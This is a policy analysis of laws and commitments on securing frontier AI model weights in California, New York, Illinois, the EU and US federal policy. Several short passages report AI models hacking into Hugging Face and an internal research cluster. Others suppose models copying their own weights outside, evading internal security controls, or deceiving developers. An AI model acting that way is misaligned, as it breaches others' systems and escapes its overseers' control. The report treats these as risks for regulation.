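California's SB 53 has been enforceable for eleven months, but the Attorney General does not appear to have brought a weight-security case under it. An investigation could be under way without public notice. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the group believed OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI disputed this, and no court has ruled on it. The accusation concerned safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour,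 not the security of its weights.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well prepared California's Office of Emergency Services is. Its clearest public decision so far is the official's statement in August that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold. The office's first yearly summary of incidents and the Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports are both due from 1 January 2027. The whistleblower summary may show that employees have complained, but not whether any complaint concerned weights.

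To prepare for the same date, New York has opened registration and, EconoTimes reported, created an AI unit under its Attorney General. Neither New York nor Illinois can have brought a case under its AI law yet. Federal action could displace some of these state powers before the states use them.

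## Federal commitments, preemption and equivalent rules

Between late 2023 and January 2025, the federal government required leading AI developers to report how they protected their model weights. No general federal duty has replaced that requirement. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary and covers model behavior rather than the security of weights. Several proposals in Congress would override the state laws, but it is uncertain whether a federal duty to protect weights would replace them.

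### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order covered companies that were training, or intended to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the three states later adopted. These companies had to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights, what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, and how the companies protected the training process against sophisticated threats. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now marks the order as defunct.

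The order set no minimum level of protection. A company that let 900 engineers copy its weights could have complied by reporting that fact, much as it could under California's law. But the report went to the government, not the public, so the company had no reason to leave out details that would help a thief. Unlike the state laws, the order did not require a company to keep using the measures it reported.

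In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the federal government's right to a confidential account of each company's defences.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

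webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, gives the fullest account of the accord's text. Each company must have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls must monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

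ANI's account of the accord does not mention weights, and it mentions cybersecurity as a model capability rather than as protection for the model. A company could therefore test whether its model can hack into a power station, have an auditor confirm that the tests work, and still leave the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. The accord does cover some weight security, because a model that copied its own weights to an outside server would probably have accessed that server in an unintended way, but it does not seem to cover theft by people. The voluntary commitments of 2023 included an explicit promise to protect weights.

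On 3 December the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it plans to introduce the internal controls, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

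These steps could help protect weights if a company chose to include weight security in its standards and asked the auditor to test it, but the reported terms do not require this. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if it then learned nothing about its security for months.

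### What could make the accord binding

Nothing in the accord itself makes it enforceable. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law "over time" might make sense, but did not commit to supporting any particular law.

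Other laws could make parts of the accord enforceable. If a large frontier developer wrote the accord's audit into its framework under SB 53, California could penalize it for skipping the audit. A developer that falsely announced that an auditor had approved its safety controls might also violate SB 53's ban on false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, though it would have to show that the false claim mattered to consumers. SB 53, a state law, is currently one of the more direct ways to enforce a promise made to the president, and a federal law that overrode it could remove that option.

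The federal government has also arranged to examine some models before release. On 5 May 2026 the administration announced voluntary agreements between several leading developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. An executive order of 2 June then formalized the opportunity for such reviews, according to the consultancy EY. But the review framework was still secret on 9 September, when ARI (2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release it. At that point outsiders could not tell whether it included any conditions on weight security.

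The reviews could create a new risk if an agency received a copy of the weights instead of testing the model through an interface, because a thief could then steal the weights from the agency as well as the developer. The developer's framework under state law should cover that copy while the weights remain unreleased, but the developer would have little control over a government computer.

### Executive action against state laws

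Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state laws, and so can a federal agency acting within powers Congress has given it. Neither an executive order nor a voluntary accord can repeal a state statute.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety standard to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones, and put some of the affected states' broadband funding at risk. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission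 to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The task force does not appear to have sued over the weight-security provisions of any of the three states. If it did, it would probably argue that a state may not regulate a business that operates nationwide. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though most of the costs fell on farmers in other states. New York's law is easier to defend than California's on this point because it expressly covers only models with a link to the state.

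A free speech challenge might be more dangerous to the state laws. The December 2025 order singles out laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. California could answer that encryption and access controls are matters of fact, while the definition of hate speech is a matter of opinion. Still, the states could have mostly avoided this objection by regulating conduct instead of requiring disclosure, for example by requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights.

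A successful lawsuit would remove a state duty without replacing it, because a court cannot write a federal one. It might remove only part of the duty. If a court struck down only the requirement to publish a framework, the company might still have to write and follow one, depending on whether the court thought the rest of the law could operate without that requirement.

### Proposals in Congress

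Congress does not appear to have enacted any of the 2026 proposals to preempt state frontier AI laws. The proposals differ in what would replace the weight-security duty.

| Proposal | Status | Likely effect on the state weight-security duty |
|---|---|---|
| White House policy framework | Recommendations to Congress | Removes it, unless Congress adds a federal duty |
| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft, June 2026 | Displaces it for three years; federal frontier rules might replace it |
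| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Proposed in the House, July 2026 | Replaces it if the federal risk framework must cover weights |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation, September 2026 | Overrides it; a federal duty of care might cover weights |

The White House's plan would preempt state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* lists it as not enacted. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep general laws, such as those against fraud, so they could still sue a company for lying to customers about its security, but probably not for quietly breaking a promise in the company's own framework.

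The national security argument for preemption is unusually strong for model weights because the most capable thieves work for foreign governments. A state emergency office lacks the intelligence capabilities to identify them and the means to deter them. This supports a federal duty to protect weights, but it does not justify preempting state duties without creating a federal one.

The House proposals come closer to replacing the state duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a temporary override of state laws on AI development, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the wording could preempt all three frontier developer laws. The draft would also create federal requirements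 for frontier models, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state requirements.

If Congress passed a three-year override of state law that took effect in March 2027, it would last until March 2030. Illinois's yearly audits, due to begin in January 2028, could not start until then unless the federal law required something similar. Companies would also have less reason to keep their published commitments on securing weights during that time, since no state could penalize them for breaking one.

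In July, Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and continuing assessments, with duties that vary by developer size. The list does not name weight security, but risk-management frameworks could be required to cover it, as they are in the states. If so, a federal audit would improve on the laws of California and New York, which do not require audits. Otherwise, the bill could keep most of SB 53's structure but lose the part about weights.

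The Senate draft might require more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care usually means taking reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If it covered harm done by someone who stole the weights, it would create something like the minimum security standard in California's vetoed SB 1047, but it would do little to protect weights if it covered only harm to a company's own customers.

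LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the Great American AI Act the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI would support a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. For weight security, narrower preemption could mean leaving each state duty in force until a federal duty on the same subject begins. Companies would face overlapping rules for a while, but keeping the three states' weight-security clauses should add little cost because they are nearly identical. Ending the state laws early would also deprive Congress of much of the evidence that Singer and colleagues expect SB 53 to produce.

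None of these proposals would change Article 55 of the EU AI Act. If Congress removed the state duties without replacing them, American developers that offer their most capable models in Europe would still have to protect those models adequately under EU law.

### Federal rules that can stand in for state ones

SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules on reporting critical safety incidents. Its requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.

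A developer must declare to the office that it intends to use the alternative. It then complies with California's incident rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones, and failing to meet the federal rules violates SB 53. Because guidance documents qualify, California could in principle enforce a voluntary federal standard against companies that chose to rely on it. The September accord would be a poor candidate because its reported terms do not require companies to report incidents to the government.

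The clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer that used a designated federal rule would still owe all the framework duties, including the one on model weights. Congress could remove those duties through preemption.

California does not appear to have designated any federal rule, and no candidate is obvious. The proposed federal rule on critical infrastructure would cover the silent theft of weights, which California's incident rule does not. But it is meant to collect reports of cyberattacks in general, so it might not meet the requirement that a designated rule be intended to address catastrophic risk. It also would not cover some incidents that California's rule does, such as a model deceiving its developer without breaching any network.

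A designation by California would not change a developer's duties in New York or Illinois. If a federal rule gave developers ten days to report an incident, California could accept it because it would be stricter than the state's own 15-day deadline. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, so a company that relied on the federal deadline in all three states would miss the other two deadlines. For one federal report to replace all three state reports, the federal deadline would have to be about 72 hours, and either each state would have to accept the rule under its own law or Congress would have to preempt the state requirements.

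California's clause does not cover foreign rules either. A signatory of the EU code that reported a theft of model weights that led to a death to the AI Office within five days would still have to report the theft to California.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have accepted a developer's agreement to be bound by the EU's requirements. This option could have been stricter on weight security than SB 315, which sets no minimum level of protection.

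Much would have depended on what "bound" meant. The European Commission enforces the AI Act for models the Act covers, but it has no duty to enforce a promise made to Illinois. If a company agreed to the EU's requirements and then neglected them, an Illinois court might have had to decide what "adequate" cybersecurity means, which the EU has not yet settled. If the agreement alone had been enough, a company could have met the Illinois requirement without improving its security.

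## How the companies responded

Most leading developers signed the whole EU code, but xAI signed only the chapter on security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. In the United States, Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI supported it only after it became law, then asked California to make it stricter. Large developers could accept the American duties fairly easily, partly because California's legislature had weakened SB 53 to meet objections.

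### Who signed the EU code

Some 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, the day before Article 55 took effect, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories of the full code. A September version of its list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had 21, after eight lesser-known companies left and one joined. These changes make little difference to weight security, because the Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all stayed on the list.

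xAI said it would sign the Safety and Security chapter because it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Its complaints concerned the rest of the code and the AI Act. LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Signs EU AI Act's Code of Practice on Safety* reports that it considered other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright terms too broad. Signing did not prove that xAI's security was good, and its published framework had scored poorly in the SaferAI comparison.

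Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also objected that it went further than the AI Act and could slow AI progress in Europe (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). None of these reported objections is specifically about protecting weights.

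Kaplan had a point about uncertainty, since the code does not settle whether a company must plan for attacks by states. But Article 55 binds Meta whether or not it signs, and the article's requirement of "adequate" protection is even vaguer than the code. By refusing to sign, Meta avoided promising to report a theft within five days or to send the AI Office a Model Report, but it gave up the clearest available way to show that its security is adequate. Meta was still missing from the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

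Companies had practical reasons to sign the EU code of practice. The Decoder reports that OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to comply with EU rules and expand in Europe. Mistral signed even though it had recently asked the EU to delay the AI Act for two years. The European Commission promises signatories "increased trust" in its *General FAQ*, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

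In July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety and security work fitted the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code, but by November the Commission was asking them how many incidents they had had and how they had changed their security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Objections to the code's drafts

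Developers pressed for looser security rules while the experts were drafting the code. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model providers acknowledged that the second draft had clarified some points but still wanted changes. One respondent called that draft's expectations for protecting stored weights overly prescriptive and asked for an approach based on risks and outcomes. The third draft moved toward that approach, and the final code kept some of the flexibility by allowing substitutes for its listed measures.

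In a joint statement that EuroISPA (2025) published in May, trade associations also warned that without further changes the code would risk creating legal uncertainty and deterring companies from participating. Almost every leading Western developer then signed, so the fear proved largely unfounded, although the late changes may have helped.

The software association SIIA cautioned that rigid transparency rules might expose trade secrets or security flaws. The final code largely avoids this problem because the detailed account goes only to the AI Office. By contrast, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, worried in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft's weaker transparency requirements and choice of systemic risks would hurt smaller developers. The appliedAI Institute asked the AI Office to assess the ongoing cost of compliance and simplify the process for smaller firms.

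Few of these comments concerned the defences themselves, although HackerOne had separately recommended bug bounties and red-teaming.

### Positions on the state laws

Anthropic supported SB 53 before the final votes. In a letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. It also argued that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

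OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom for OpenAI in August 2025 that California should treat companies that met federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

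Under that proposal, a company's duty to report stolen weights could have depended on which framework it relied on. A company relying on the EU code would have had to report a theft even if it had hurt nobody, which SB 53 does not require, but it would have reported to the AI Office instead of California. A company relying on a voluntary federal framework might have had no duty to report the theft.

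Google took no public position on SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. They had several complaints besides those about redactions and the lack of time to fix violations:

- A company might not know all the facts within the 15 days allowed for an incident report.
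- A $1 million penalty for a paperwork error would be excessive.
- Criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the risk summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services.
- Small companies can build dangerous models too, so the rules should depend on a model's risk and not on its developer's size.

The complaint about the deadline is weak, because the report needs only a short statement and the company can amend it later. The concern about paperwork penalties is also overstated, since $1 million is a maximum and the amount depends on severity. But a state office that collects summaries of how the most capable models might cause a catastrophe would be an attractive target. SB 53 requires the office to limit access to staff who need it, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk. The associations were also right that revenue is a poor indicator of danger.

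The legislature had already made large concessions. The Assembly committee's analysis says that lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and several of the changes affected weight security:

| Provision | Before the amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Reportable even without an injury | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
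| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

Opposition to the bill helps to explain the injury condition, which exempts thefts that hurt nobody. The legislature's findings do not explain it. The Public Press dates the condition to 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly passed the bill. Wiener's communications director said the changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet. When the outlet asked who was behind individual edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer. The record therefore shows that lawmakers were responding to opponents, but not that any particular company asked for the exemption.

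In New York, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act with California's exact wording, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators then negotiated some stricter measures back into the text. The Next Web reports that OpenAI backed the resulting New York law and later supported Illinois's SB 315.

Anthropic also supported SB 315 and sent representatives to the signing. TechNet objected to the yearly audits, and its representative said that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). This objection is reasonable for vague promises but weaker for specific ones, such as having two people approve every copy of the weights.

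### Lobbying and political money

Public support for these laws existed alongside efforts to limit them. In the year to mid-August 2025, OpenAI hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, which cites Politico. Two super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, then formed to oppose AI regulation. Meta created one, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed the other, Leading the Future.

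According to *California's newly signed AI law*, which cites The New York Times, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs. Brockman's support for Leading the Future does not establish that OpenAI itself contributed. None of this spending was specifically about weight security, but a campaign against state AI regulation in general would also threaten the security duties.

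Andreessen Horowitz's head of AI policy and its chief legal officer also argued that many state bills, including those in California and New York, risked exceeding constitutional limits on regulating interstate commerce, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. Courts have not decided whether these laws exceed those limits.

Mission Local reports that Anthropic and OpenAI employees have contributed hundreds of thousands of dollars to support the congressional campaign of Wiener, who favors regulation. Those employees may disagree with their employers, so their donations are weak evidence of either company's position.

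OpenAI's record in Illinois was mixed. In April 2026 it supported SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm if they published safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Under that bill, a developer whose security was careless but not reckless might have escaped liability if terrorists used its stolen weights in an attack. OpenAI also supported SB 315, which requires a security plan but offers no such protection.

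### OpenAI's request to expand SB 53

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the two main requests. The first was for the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The second was for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, "specifically to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls".

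Neither request mentions weights. The second could help prevent a model from copying its own weights to an outside server, since the model would have to get past internal controls. It would do little to stop a spy or a dishonest engineer. The monitoring request covers only attacks on third parties, so it would not have covered the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research cluster in July.

The quoted proposal also left incident reporting unchanged. A developer would have had to watch for dangerous conduct, but would still have had to report a theft of weights only if someone was hurt. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had come closer to asking for a reporting duty when he said AI companies should be forced to disclose hacks by their agents.

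Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. He also found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", given its behaviour at the time. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

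The Next Web reports that neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson answered Politico's questions about the proposal, and the legislative session had only days left. Newsom's spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated", but the Office of Emergency Services said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

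In September OpenAI backed four other California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One would create a framework for independent safety assessments, and another would set standards for AI auditors. Such standards would partly address TechNet's objection in Illinois. They could also help protect weights if the assessments covered a company's own security.

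### Why large developers accepted the duties

The simplest explanation is that the state laws mostly required what large developers were already doing. Anthropic said so in its letter, and most of the leading companies had published frameworks before any law required them. The incident-reporting rule was also easy to accept. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company's models had met SB 53's reporting thresholds when it passed.

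This explanation has two complications. First, the duties matched existing practice partly because lawmakers had removed those that did not, such as outside audits. Second, even a familiar promise restricts a company more once the state can enforce it, because the company can no longer abandon its framework. The explanation works less well for the EU code, which requires companies to report thefts even if nobody is harmed. Developers had to comply with Article 55 whether or not they signed the code, and signing gave them a clearer way to do so.

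OpenAI's wish for a single set of rules better explains why it came to support laws in other states. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom warning of a "patchwork" drawn from about 1,000 state bills. By 2026, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* praised California, New York and Illinois for moving towards a common baseline. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that states agree on rules that later become the national standard. Its representative told Illinois senators that aligned state frameworks could create a "de facto national direction of travel".

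Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a common set of rules there saves companies a good deal of work. But this cannot explain why Anthropic supported SB 53 before New York and Illinois had copied it, or why both companies supported SB 315, whose yearly audit made Illinois's rules less like the others. They may have been willing to accept the audit because the law otherwise matched California's, or they may have wanted audits for their own sake.

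Some critics suspect that large developers support regulation because it burdens smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, made this argument about the August proposal in an interview for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said the cost of extra staff, monitoring technology and internal reviews could create a "moat" around established companies, but accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

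Fixed costs fall more heavily on smaller companies. A $20 million annual security cost would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 4% for one with $500 million.

SB 53 is poorly suited to hurting small rivals, however, because it exempts smaller companies from the security plan. Lawmakers widened that exemption while trying to satisfy the bill's opponents, and Anthropic's letter praised the exemption. The Public Press counted only five companies that the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The three business groups wanted the rules to cover risky models from small developers, which fits the theory better, but they opposed the bill.

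The theory is also weak when applied to rivals that publish their weights, including many of the Chinese developers that Lehane describes as only months behind. The security duties end once the weights are public, so these companies don't have to keep paying to protect a released model.
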